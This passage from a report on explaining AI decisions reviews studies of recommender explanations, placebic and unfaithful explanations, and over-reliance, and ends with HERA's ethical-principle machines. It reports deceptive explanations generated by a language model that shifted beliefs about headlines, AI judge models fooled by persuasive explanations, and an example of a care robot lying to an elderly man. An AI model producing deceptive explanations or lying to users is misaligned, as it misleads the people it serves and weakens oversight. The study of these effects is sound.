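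The explanation that scored 3.32 also shows that people can like a film and dislike the reason they get for it. The films it applied to were the most popular in the study, averaging 4.73 when people didn't see the explanation. Shmaryahu and colleagues blame the explanation's length, since it was by far the longest they tested and participants later said they preferred short ones. But Wardatzky and colleagues found that longer explanations did better. Perhaps people enjoy a detailed paragraph but not a long list of actors and genres. In both studies, length varied with content, so neither shows how long an explanation should be.

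### Rating the same item twice

The fact that users want or like explanations is poor evidence that the explanations help them. In the second experiment by Herlocker and colleagues, 86% of the 97 people who answered a survey wanted MovieLens to add explanations, but the researchers could not measure any improvement in people's decisions about films. The experiment may have missed a small benefit, but just as many people would have wanted explanations if they had no benefit.

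Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney proposed a more direct test of effectiveness in *Explaining Recommendations* (2005). A participant rates an item after reading only the explanation, then tries the item and rates it again:

gap = rating after the explanation − rating after trying the item

A positive gap means the explanation oversold the item, and a negative gap means it undersold it. Bilgic and Mooney call overselling "promotion" and contrast it with "satisfaction", meaning satisfaction with the item rather than with the explanation. They think an explanation should help users make an informed judgment rather than sell them something. The items in their study were books, and participants read online reviews instead of the books.

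Positive and negative gaps can cancel out when averaged. If an explanation makes someone expect to love two films and hate two others, and she finds all four mediocre, the gaps might be +3, +3, −3 and −3. Their average is zero, although every prediction was badly wrong. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore average the sizes of the gaps, which gives 3 in this example. They report the signed average separately because it shows the direction of the error. In earlier research, they had found that people consider overselling less helpful than underselling, especially for expensive goods.

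Ignoring the sign still leaves a problem. Suppose a viewer would rate three films 2, 4 and 6 out of 7 after watching them.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Average size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after watching | 2 | 4 | 6 | |
| Rating after an empty explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Rating after an informative but overenthusiastic one | 3 | 6 | 7 | 1.33 |

Both explanations get the same score, but she can't tell the films apart with the first, whereas the second lets her rank them correctly. An empty explanation does well because people who know nothing tend to choose the middle of the scale, where they can be wrong by at most 3 points, while a prediction of 7 can be wrong by 6. Bilgic and Mooney also looked at the correlation between the two sets of ratings, which would show that the empty explanation is uninformative. Another precaution is to report how many people declined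 to guess, because the average excludes them.

### Explanations made to measure

Tintarev and Masthoff expected explanations to work better when tailored to the user, and they used this method to test that. In four experiments, each participant said which features she cared about, such as the actors or the director, and then received one of three kinds of explanation.

Generic explanations gave no details, for example "This movie is one of the top 100 movies in the Internet Movie Database." For cameras, the generic explanation was a bar chart of customer ratings. Untailored explanations mentioned features such as the genre and the director without regard to the participant's tastes. Tailored explanations mentioned the features that mattered to the participant, and for films could also include a note that the film belonged to a genre she didn't want to see. The researchers chose items at random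 rather than with a real recommender because they also wanted to know whether explanations help people recognize items they won't like.

In the first three experiments, participants read customer reviews on Amazon instead of trying the item. In the fourth, they watched short films. Ratings ran from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Kind of explanation | Average size of gap | Rating of the explanation | No opinion about the item |
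|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, 46 people | Generic | 1.38 | 2.38 | 8.8% |
| | Untailored | 1.14 | 2.50 | 7.2% |
| | Tailored | 1.40 | 3.09 | 3.1% |
| Films, 33 people | Untailored | 0.96 | 2.72 | 4.3% |
| | Tailored | 1.33 | 3.31 | 15.2% |
| Cameras, 47 people | Generic | 1.77 | 2.83 | 23.9% |
| | Untailored | 1.14 | 2.38 | 16.7% |
| | Tailored | 1.88 | 3.27 | 1.6% |
| Short films, 48 people | Generic | 1.09 | 2.55 | 28.9% |
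| | Untailored | 1.78 | 3.51 | 7.0% |
| | Tailored | 1.69 | 3.21 | 11.4% |

(The researchers dropped the generic kind from their analysis of the second experiment, because most of the people who received it had left or clicked through in under 90 seconds.)

In each of the first three experiments, people rated the tailored explanations highest but made more accurate predictions with the untailored ones. This was clearest in the camera experiment. Hardly anyone with a tailored explanation said they had no opinion of the camera, so the explanations made people feel able to judge it, but their judgments were further from their later ratings than those of people with untailored explanations.

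Some of the advantage of untailored explanations could come from the people who declined to guess, who might have guessed badly. By a rough calculation, if all of them had been wrong by 3 points, the average gap would rise to about 1.45 for untailored explanations and 1.90 for tailored ones. The two averages would meet, at about 1.95, only if everyone who declined had been wrong by 6 points, the most the scale allows. So their missing guesses are unlikely to explain the result.

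The reviews are a more serious weakness, because 326 of the 370 customer ratings of the cameras in the experiment (88%) were good. Someone who reads such reviews will probably end up with a high opinion of the camera whether or not it would suit her. The gap therefore partly measures how well an explanation predicts how much Amazon's customers liked the camera.

When people watched the films themselves, the pattern did not recur. The tailored explanations did slightly better than the untailored ones on accuracy and slightly worse on popularity. The generic kind had the smallest gap, but more than a quarter of its ratings were missing and many of the rest were in the middle of the scale, as with the empty explanation in the example above. Tintarev and Masthoff blame the choice of films for the lower popularity of the tailored explanations. Short films rarely have famous actors, and for animations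 the explanation named the voice actors rather than characters such as Bugs Bunny.

They conclude that personalization was clearly detrimental to effectiveness in most cases. "Clearly" seems too strong, because the difference between tailored and untailored explanations was statistically significant only for cameras. It is safer to conclude that none of the four experiments showed a significant gain in accuracy from tailoring, although people liked tailored explanations better in three of them. A company that tested only for satisfaction would have adopted tailored explanations and assumed they helped its customers.

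A tailored explanation might mislead a user. Telling her that her favourite actor is in a film raises her hopes, but he may have a small part or perform badly. The explanation is true and gives the kind of fact she asked for, but it doesn't predict very well whether she will enjoy the film.

Explanations still helped participants form an opinion. In the fourth experiment, participants had no opinion of a film 35.6% of the time when they rated it on its title alone, but only 15.9% of the time after an explanation. The mostly positive bar charts did not make people overrate the cameras, although the researchers had predicted they would. Some participants complained that a chart summarized only six reviews, and others distrusted a chart with no bad ratings.

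### Choosing which true things to mention

A store can influence its customers without inventing anything. In *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023) tested explanations that draw on real opinions but select them unevenly. They measured which film people picked, not how they rated it.

The 129 participants first went through 400 films and marked which ones they had seen and how much they had liked them. Three collaborative filtering methods together ranked the films that each participant had not seen. The researchers divided this ranking into thirds and gave the participant twelve choices, each between three films, one from each third. For someone with 300 unseen films, the first choice would be between the films ranked 1st, 101st and 201st. The researchers could therefore predict which of the three the participant would probably like best. Participants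 had to imagine that they were travelling alone and could watch one of the three films for free.

For the explanations, paid workers extracted short phrases, such as "suspenseful" or "low budget effects", from good and bad reviews of each film. A neutral explanation combined two positive phrases with two negative ones. A mildly biased explanation had three phrases of one kind and one of the other, and an extremely biased one had four of the same kind. In most choices, two of the three films had neutral explanations and the third, picked at random, had a biased one. Participants saw the phrases as a list with thumbs up or down in some choices and as ordinary sentences in others.

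The bias significantly affected which films people chose. It had an effect in both formats, but a stronger one with lists. Because chance decided which film got the biased explanation, the result can't be due to better films getting better explanations, which was the problem with the comparison by Shmaryahu and colleagues.

It is less certain that people chose worse films as a result. Nobody watched the films, so "worse" means lower in the recommenders' predicted ranking. For an individual viewer, the negative reviews may have been right and the ranking wrong. Finding out would require letting people watch and rate the films they chose, as Tintarev and Masthoff did in their fourth experiment.

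A fact-checker could compare every phrase with the reviews and find nothing wrong. A counterfactual test of the recommender would not reveal the bias either, because these explanations describe the films, not why the program suggested them. To detect the bias, an auditor would need the phrases that the store left out and would have to check whether it omits more unfavorable phrases for films it wants to promote.

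### What people say they want

In surveys, participants answer questions about explanations in general rather than about a particular one. After the experiment by Shmaryahu and colleagues, participants said how important various properties of an explanation were to them. Ease of understanding came first, and they also wanted explanations to be accurate, convincing and short. The only property they did not consider important was a full account of how the recommender works.

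Shmaryahu and colleagues take this as support for giving people simple reasons unrelated to the computation. But they never showed participants a full account of the mechanism to compare with the simple reasons. And people who don't want all the details may still object to a false reason. In the terms that Kulesza and colleagues borrowed from logic, the participants cared little about completeness, but they weren't asked separately about soundness. Their wish for accuracy might include soundness, or they might only have meant that the actor named in the explanation should really be in the film.

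People's general opinions don't always match how they behave or what they say about particular examples. About 71% said that explanations could help them understand a recommendation and might influence their decision, yet most did not open an explanation when it was one click away. When 93 people described the explanation they had liked best, 52% described one about the content of films and 33% described one based on other people's tastes. Yet the explanation with the highest rating was based on other people's tastes, and scored 3.83 against 3.74 for the best one about content.

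Half of these participants had taken a course in machine learning and a quarter had taken one in recommender systems, but the researchers found no significant differences between groups. General knowledge of how recommenders work does not reveal how this one picked a particular film, so better-informed users might not have recognized that the program never used the stated reason. The system also told everyone that it had recommended the film "because" of that reason.

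Nobody told the participants that a separate program had supplied that reason afterwards, so their ratings show how they reacted to explanations they could reasonably take literally. To find out whether people accept post-hoc reasons when they know the reasons are post-hoc, a researcher could tell half of the participants where the explanations come from and compare the two groups' ratings.

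## Testing whether an explanation wins more trust than it should

Suppose a bank gives its loan officers a program that predicts whether borrowers will repay. The bank then adds an explanation to each prediction, and in the next survey the officers say they trust the program more. The added trust is useful if they now follow more of the program's correct predictions, but they may also be following more of its mistakes, which researchers call over-reliance. The survey can't measure over-reliance, because the officers don't know which predictions were mistakes.

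### Four groups of loan officers

The bank can find out by using old loans, since it already knows who repaid them.

1. The tester picks a set of old loans and makes sure that the program was wrong about many of them. If the program is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 100 would contain only about five mistakes.
2. She assigns the officers to four groups at random. Everyone sees the same applications and the same predictions, but each group gets a different kind of explanation.
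3. Each officer gives her own opinion, then sees the prediction and makes a final decision. The most informative cases are those where she disagreed with the program at first, because only there can it change her mind.
4. The tester counts how often officers accept correct predictions and, separately, how often they accept wrong ones.
5. At the end, she asks the officers how much they trust the program.

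For an applicant who, according to the program, will not repay, the groups might see the following.

| Group | Explanation | What the group adds to the test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | None | The effect of the prediction alone |
| Empty | "The program calculated this from the applicant's data." | The effect of getting a sentence that looks like a reason |
| Misleading | "She has moved house three times in two years." (True, but the program doesn't use it.) | The effect of a plausible reason |
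| Faithful | "She was late with payments on two other loans." (The program does use this.) | The effect of the real reason |

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues recommend including an empty (placebic) explanation so that researchers can tell whether people responded to an explanation's content or merely to having one. The tester should match the misleading and faithful explanations in length and style, and run counterfactual tests to confirm that only the latter is faithful.

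The groups also have to be large enough. Suppose officers accept 40% of wrong predictions without an explanation and 50% with one. If each officer made only one decision, the bank would need nearly 400 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need fewer if each officer made many decisions, though the number wouldn't fall in proportion, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

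### More trust and worse decisions

In this imaginary example, officers decide on 100 old loans. The program was right about 60 of them and wrong about 40. An officer who rejects a wrong prediction makes the right decision. The figures are averages per officer, and trust is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Stated trust | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right decisions |
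|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 42 of 60 (70%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 66 |
| Empty | 4.4 | 45 of 60 (75%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 65 |
| Misleading | 5.2 | 48 of 60 (80%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 60 |
| Faithful | 4.5 | 48 of 60 (80%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 76 |

A bank that looked only at trust would choose the misleading explanation, although it leads to the worst decisions. The bank would make the same choice if it counted how often officers follow the program, because they accept 76 predictions with the misleading explanation, 60 with the faithful one and 58 with none. The faithful explanation barely changes how many predictions officers accept, but it improves their decisions by changing which ones they accept.

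Even the number of right decisions can hide the problem. If the program were right about 90 loans in 100 and the officers accepted the same percentages of its right and wrong predictions as before, they would make 69 right decisions without an explanation and 75 with the misleading one. But they would also accept 70% of the program's mistakes instead of 40%. An officer who accepted every prediction would make 90 right decisions, but then nobody would be checking the program. The bank therefore needs to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions separately.

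### Empty reasons at a copying machine

The best-known evidence on empty reasons comes from requests made by people, not from automated decisions. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", and others heard a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

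| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour: share who agreed | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour: share who agreed | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but made no difference when it was large. Langer and colleagues had predicted both results because they thought people follow a familiar script, agreeing to a favour when given a reason, until the request is inconvenient enough to make them think about it.

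Later writers often left out the results for large favours. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman cited the experiment as showing that people accept almost any statement in the form of an explanation, but 76% of those who heard the empty reason for a large favour refused. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, quotes this and similar accounts and calculates the uncertainty in the results. With small favours, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of 14. Over all the requests, it raised agreement by 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. The effects for small and large favours differed by 33 points, with a standard error of 19, so the data do not firmly establish that the effect depends on the size of the favour either.

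Another weakness in the procedure is that one of the two people who made the requests knew what the researchers hoped to find, which may have affected how he asked.

Folkes ran a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), also at copying machines, and people seemed to listen to the reasons. They agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. According to the abstract, which Gelman reproduces, neither of the two studies that reused the original requests (with 42 and 96 people) replicated the original result. Langer and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That claim is much weaker than the popular one, and it gives a software company no reason to expect that any sentence with "because" will persuade its users.

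### A salad for somebody's mother

Eiband and colleagues tested the idea with a mock-up of a meal-planning app. They asked 30 people, all with a background in information technology, to choose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. She disliked salad and preferred to eat something else if that didn't affect the result too much. The app recommended a salad for lunch.

None of the ten people without explanations chose the salad, but four of the ten with empty explanations did, as did four of the ten with more informative ones. The median answers to the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" were 3 out of 5 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with informative ones.

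These groups are very small. If the empty explanations had no effect and four of the 20 people in the first two groups were going to choose the salad anyway, all four would land in the same group about 9% of the time. Eiband and colleagues therefore report no statistical tests and say only that empty explanations may produce levels of trust similar to those of real ones.

The empty explanation also contained a promise that people would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is empty, but the promise alone might have persuaded the four people in this group who chose the salad, as all of them said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. A better test would have left out the promise or also given it to the group without explanations.

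The "real" explanation wasn't faithful either. It described how an algorithm had calculated calories and nutritional values, but the app only showed prepared screens and ran no algorithm. The experiment therefore compares vague reasons with detailed ones. It also can't measure over-reliance, because the salad was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong for a woman who disliked it but wanted to lose weight.

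### Reasons for random predictions

In another study from 2019, Upol Ehsan and colleagues generated explanations for a program that plays Frogger, a video game about a frog crossing a busy road. They recorded people explaining their own moves and trained a neural network to produce similar comments for the program. Participants then rated the comments on qualities such as how human they sounded and how much confidence they inspired in the program. Given two styles of comment, participants tended to prefer the more detailed one. But the network had learned from human explanations, like the component in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, so high ratings did not indicate that the comments were faithful. Participants only gave ratings and preferences, so the study does not show whether they would have followed the program when it was wrong.

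Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, measured people's behaviour by asking 162 participants to predict whether someone had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day or whether water was safe to drink. The researchers chose these tasks because people know a little about them but can't easily tell whether an answer is right. Each participant judged eight cases, saw a prediction from a system called SAL3 and could then change their answer. SAL3 was a random number generator, and the researchers selected cases so that it was wrong half the time.

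One group saw only the predictions, and the other also saw explanations that a simple algorithm put together from past cases. For example, a participant might read that a woman had a low risk of stroke because 86.36% of people with similar values also did. If fewer than 60% of similar cases matched the prediction, participants instead saw a list of some features and a statement that, with other values, the system would have predicted the opposite.

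Sadeghi and colleagues say that the information in these explanations was incomplete but not wrong or fabricated. That is true of the percentages. But SAL3 ignored every feature, so the statement about what the system would have predicted is false, and a counterfactual test would have shown this.

In the 473 cases where participants initially disagreed with SAL3, those given explanations were more likely to switch to its answer. The explanations multiplied the odds of switching by 2.18 (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). If a quarter of people would switch without an explanation, about 42% would switch with one, though the true figure could be anywhere from 26% to 60%. Participants given explanations were also more confident in their final answers and more likely to say they trusted the system.

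This is fairly good evidence that plausible but unfaithful explanations can make people follow a useless system. It doesn't show that the content of the explanations mattered, because no group got an empty one. No group got a faithful one either. For SAL3, "This prediction is random" would have been faithful, and presumably few people would have switched after reading it.

### Arguments for the wrong answer

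Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, called explanations "deceptive" if they supported a wrong verdict, such as that a true headline is false. Their 589 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict on each one and could then revise their rating. Some participants also saw explanations for the verdicts. Everyone received a mix of correct and wrong verdicts.

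A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false news headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The explanations therefore made the system's mistakes more harmful, although most of the effect came from the verdict alone.

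Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference could simply reflect the limits of the rating scale. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down three after a deceptive one. If people's first ratings usually lean the right way, deceptive explanations have more room to change them, which would produce a difference even if the two kinds were equally convincing. The comparison with bare verdicts doesn't have this problem, since both groups were pushed in the same wrong direction.

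The honest explanations were not faithful in this report's sense. The researchers chose each verdict themselves by giving the language model GPT-3 a headline and having it complete either "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", so neither kind of explanation could describe how a system had reached the verdict. They kept only the texts that were most relevant to the headline and least repetitive. The experiment shows the effect of well-chosen arguments for a wrong answer. This matters to the bank because its program will sometimes be wrong, and a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction is an argument for a wrong answer, whether or not anyone meant to deceive the officer.

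### Song contest listeners

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) got a different result. They played 80 people short clips of songs from the Eurovision Song Contest and asked whether each song had come first or last. They then showed the participants predictions from a supposed AI system, deliberately wrong half of the time, and let them change their answers. Half of the participants also saw plausible but unfaithful explanations, which they call bogus.

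Seven of the 40 people given bogus explanations switched to the system's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 given none. When switching was a mistake, people with explanations switched 7% of the time and those without switched 9% of the time. People with explanations also thought the system less likely to predict the next winner. Yet they scored it higher on a trust questionnaire, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2.

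A bank that used only the questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations increased reliance, when if anything people relied on the system slightly less. But the differences in trust and behaviour may both be due to chance. Only 31 people completed the questionnaire. The difference in behaviour was three people out of 40, or 7.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9, so the explanations could have reduced the share of people who switched by as much as 25 points or raised it by as much as 10.

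Before anyone saw a prediction, the group that later got explanations had also identified more of the songs correctly (70%, against 63% in the other group), and one person in that group knew all the winning songs. People who know the answers have less reason to switch. The study is therefore good evidence that bogus explanations don't always persuade people, but only weak evidence that they make people less likely to accept a prediction.

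### Why some people resist

In the studies by Sadeghi and colleagues and by Spillner and colleagues, participants gave their own answer before seeing the system's, and the system was wrong half the time. The studies differ most obviously in their tasks, since people could judge a song by listening to it, but few can judge whether water is safe from its concentration of dissolved solids. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that explanations have the most influence when people can't assess the result themselves. They cite an experiment in which many more people said they had ignored the AI when judging the mood of a text than when answering questions from a law school admission test.

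This theory is plausible, but comparing the two studies doesn't prove it. Spillner and colleagues found ChatGPT's unrestricted explanations so convincing that they deliberately weakened them, telling it to base each one on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Their participants may have resisted because the explanations were poor, not because they could hear the songs. A researcher could separate these two causes by giving easy and difficult songs the same kind of explanation.

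People who can check a system's answer can't always check its explanation. The song contest system supposedly knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics, but some of its explanations praised the singer's emotive delivery or the tempo. No participant mentioned this mismatch. Most of those who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible, including people who had rejected all the system's suggestions. Participants seem to have relied on their own listening without noticing that some explanations could not be faithful.

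A faithful explanation can give people something to check. Sadeghi and colleagues mention a program that recognized wolves by the snow in the background. People rightly trusted the program less once an explanation revealed this. A flaw in an explanation's argument can also help people judge it. Danry and colleagues found that a deceptive explanation of a false headline was 0.35 points less convincing if its conclusion didn't follow from its reasons, but they found no significant difference for true headlines.

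Prior beliefs also matter, especially how sure people are of them. In the study by Sadeghi and colleagues, people who had no confidence in their first answer switched about 71% of the time without an explanation and 87% with one. For confident people, the figures were 10% and 14%. The researchers expected explanations to affect less confident people more, but found no significant evidence of this. When the system agreed with someone's first answer, it made them much more confident, even though its agreement was worthless.

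Confidence in one's knowledge protects against a deceptive explanation only if it is well founded. Danry and colleagues asked participants how much they knew about each topic. Those who claimed to know more were, if anything, more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. The researchers did not test what these participants knew, so they may have overestimated their knowledge. A bank should therefore include even its most experienced officers in the test.

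There is less evidence about stakes. The copying machine experiment suggests that people consider a reason more carefully when saying yes is more inconvenient, but that result is uncertain, and letting someone copy 20 pages is only a minor inconvenience. Participants in the other studies also had little to lose. They were choosing lunch for an imaginary woman, entering a raffle for gift cards or competing for a place on a leaderboard.

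High stakes may not make a loan officer careful, because a mistake mostly harms the applicant. An officer with fifty applications to finish by lunchtime may treat each prediction as a way to save time, even if it decides whether a family can buy a house. A realistic test should therefore give participants the same workload and kinds of cases as a loan officer.

### AI models as judges

Some companies save time by having AI models evaluate other AI models' answers, which often come with an explanation. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that can process both text and images. Each model saw a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the answer the same and changed only the explanation.

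Without an explanation, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. With an ordinary explanation written to support the answer, they rejected 29.7%. Explanations that used persuasion techniques, such as threats, had about the same effect. The models also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. As in the example of the bank, this improvement offset most of the damage in the total, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

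To analyse this pattern, Cai and colleagues use two measures from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well someone can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes:

discrimination = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

criterion = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of correct answers rejected)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower criterion means the judge accepts answers more readily. For the imaginary loan officers, the faithful explanation raises discrimination from 0.78 to 1.37 and leaves the criterion almost unchanged (−0.14 and −0.16). The misleading one lowers discrimination to 0.32 and the criterion to −0.68.

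Plausible explanations made the AI models more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, lowering their criterion by about 0.4 on average. There was no clear change in discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Even on easy questions, 93.2% of which the models could answer correctly themselves, persuasive explanations reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

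Empty explanations instead made the models slightly less likely to accept an answer, and explanations taken from a different question made them much less likely to. The models apparently responded to reasons that supported the particular answer, not to just any reason. Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, went against the trend and rejected more wrong answers with plausible explanations than without, although Luna accepted more of them on a separate set of pictures.

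These results show a risk in replacing the loan officers in the test with AI models. The models might share people's weakness for plausible explanations, or they might react differently, as they seem to with empty ones. If misleading explanations mislead the models too, the models are also a poor safeguard against them. When Cai and colleagues told the models to judge conservatively, the share of wrong answers rejected rose by 22.7 percentage points for one model but fell by one point for another, so a company has to test the model it uses as a judge on answers known to be wrong.

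## Explaining a machine that applies explicit ethical principles

A few experimental machines decide what to do by testing each option against an ethical principle, a written rule that sorts actions into permissible and impermissible ones. Their decisions should be easy to explain faithfully because anyone with access to the principle can read it, as with MYCIN's rules. But machines with different principles often reach the same verdict, so a reason that is faithful for one may be false for another.

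### How HERA judges an action

HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents") is a software library that gives robots a choice of ethical principles. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) present the library and a talking robot that uses it. They include several principles partly because a robot can hesitate and ask a person what to do when its principles conflict.

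HERA needs a model of the situation, which a person has to write. The model contains:

- the available actions, including doing nothing
- their possible consequences
- the mechanisms, which state when each consequence occurs
- the consequences that the machine intends by each action
- a number, *u*, for each action and consequence, which is positive if it is good, negative if it is bad and zero if it is neutral.

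To judge an action, the program assumes that the machine performs it, works out the consequences from the mechanisms and checks whether the formula for the principle is true. For principles that depend on causes, HERA counts one event as the cause of another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. It checks the latter condition by switching the first event off and recalculating the rest, so the machine runs a counterfactual test as part of its decision.

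The utilitarian principle permits an action if no alternative has a higher total value:

U(action) ≥ U(alternative), for every alternative

Here *U* is the sum of *u* over everything that is true after the action, including harms that did not happen.

The principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, permits harm as a side effect of doing good but not as a means to it. Bentzen had earlier formalized it for robots. In HERA, an action must meet five conditions to be permissible under the principle.

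1. The action itself is not bad: u(action) ≥ 0.
2. No intended consequence is bad: u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended consequence *c*.
3. At least one intended consequence is good: u(c) > 0.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one: there are no *c* and *d* such that *c* causes *d*, u(c) < 0 and u(d) > 0.
5. The consequences that the action causes are good on balance: their values add up to more than 0.

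### One rescue, two reasons

Suppose a program controls the fans in a road tunnel where a fire has trapped five people in smoke. If it starts a fan, the air around them clears and they survive, but the smoke drifts towards a worker and injures him. The program intends only the rescue. The survival of the five counts +5 and their death −5, while the worker's injury counts −1 and his escaping it +1. Starting the fan is neutral in itself. (The tunnel is imaginary. The numbers are those that Lindner and colleagues use for a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one.)

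In a second tunnel, the fan can't clear the air, and the five can escape only through emergency doors that unlock when a worker's wristband reports an injury. If the program starts the fan, the smoke injures the worker, his wristband opens the doors and the five survive. A third tunnel is like the first, except that the program could instead open a side exit, which would save the five without hurting anyone.

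| | Injury is a side effect | Injury is the means | Side effect, but there is a side exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total with the fan | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Best total without the fan | −5 + 1 = −4 | −5 + 1 = −4 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| If the fan ran but the worker stayed unhurt, would the five survive? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Utilitarian machine | Permits the fan | Permits the fan | Forbids the fan |
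| Double effect machine | Permits the fan | Forbids the fan | Permits the fan |

After the rescue in the first tunnel, the operator could tell the worker's family that the harm was only a side effect. That is true, and many people would find it persuasive. If the tunnel has a double effect machine, the explanation is also faithful, because the machine would have rejected the fan if the injury had been the means of rescue, though it is incomplete. If the tunnel has a utilitarian machine, the statement is false as an explanation of the decision. The utilitarian formula does not include how the injury and the rescue are connected, and in the second tunnel the same machine would injure the worker to open the doors.

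The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. "There was no better option" faithfully explains the utilitarian machine's decision in the first tunnel, but not the double effect machine's, because that machine does not compare options. In the third tunnel, for example, it permits using the fan even though the side exit would hurt nobody.

Naming the principle isn't always enough either. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) gives a different version, which allows an action with bad effects only if the action is unavoidable. That version would presumably forbid the fan in the third tunnel. A family told only that the machine "follows the principle of double effect" would not know which version it had used.

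Lindner and colleagues give a less dramatic example of harm as a means. A care robot tells the elderly Mr. Smith that it will end up in the junkyard unless he exercises. This is a lie, but he believes it, exercises and becomes healthier. HERA's utilitarian principle permits the lie, but the principle of double effect forbids it because his false belief is bad and is the means to his health.

### Extracting reasons from the formula

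An engineer who writes explanations for such machines by hand might write the side-effect sentence for the wrong machine. Lindner and Möllney's *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (2019) instead has HERA derive its explanations from the same formula that produces the verdict. Quoting the whole formula would be faithful but tedious, so their method identifies the parts that decided the case.

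Their example is a trolley that is about to kill one person. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it, but then it will kill someone else. HERA applies a do-no-harm principle, which permits an action if it causes nothing bad, so it permits refraining and forbids pulling the lever. For refraining, the formula has two parts (leaving out outcomes that do not occur):

(the first person's death is not bad, or refraining does not cause it) and (the second person's survival is not bad, or refraining does not cause it)

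The method has five steps.

1. Write out the principle for the actions and consequences in this case. If the verdict was "impermissible", use the negation of the formula.
2. Have a logic program list every combination of statements that makes the formula true. Remove impossible combinations, such as those in which a death is both good and bad.
3. Reduce each combination to the smallest sets of statements that still guarantee the verdict. The sets that are true in the actual case are the sufficient reasons.
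4. Find the smallest conditions without which the verdict would change, by applying steps 2 and 3 to the opposite formula and negating the results. Drop any alternative that the facts already rule out. What remains are the necessary reasons.
5. Look for necessary reasons whose every part also appears in a single sufficient reason.

In the example, step 3 produces four sets. The facts rule out the two that assume the first person's death is not bad, leaving the following reasons.

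| Kind of reason | Why refraining is permissible |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | Refraining causes neither the first person's death nor the second person's survival. |
| Sufficient | Refraining does not cause the first person's death, and the second person's survival is not bad. |
| Necessary | Refraining does not cause the first person's death. |
| Necessary | The second person's survival is not bad, or refraining does not cause it. |
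| Necessary part of a sufficient reason | Refraining does not cause the first person's death. |

The last row is the most natural explanation to give a person, and the sufficient reasons include some rather odd remarks about survival. Lindner and Möllney think both kinds of reason are useful. Sufficient reasons show the general pattern behind a verdict, while necessary reasons show what would have had to be different to change it. A loan applicant would want the necessary reasons.

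For pulling the lever, the method finds a single sufficient reason: the second person's death is bad and pulling the lever causes it. Each part of this reason is also necessary.

The method can't produce a reason that has no basis in the formula. If it explained why the double effect machine permits the fan in the first tunnel, one necessary reason would be that the worker's injury does not cause the rescue. No such sentence could come out of the utilitarian formula, which contains only sums. (The logic in the 2019 paper can't compare sums, so the utilitarian machine would need an extended version.)

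Some verdicts have no short explanation. If pulling the lever killed both people, either death alone would be enough to forbid it, so neither would be necessary and step 5 would find nothing. The machine should name both deaths. Citing one would be accurate, but a designer who prevented only that one would get the same verdict again. Shanklin and colleagues' credit model has the same problem, because either of two bad factors triggers the same penalty.

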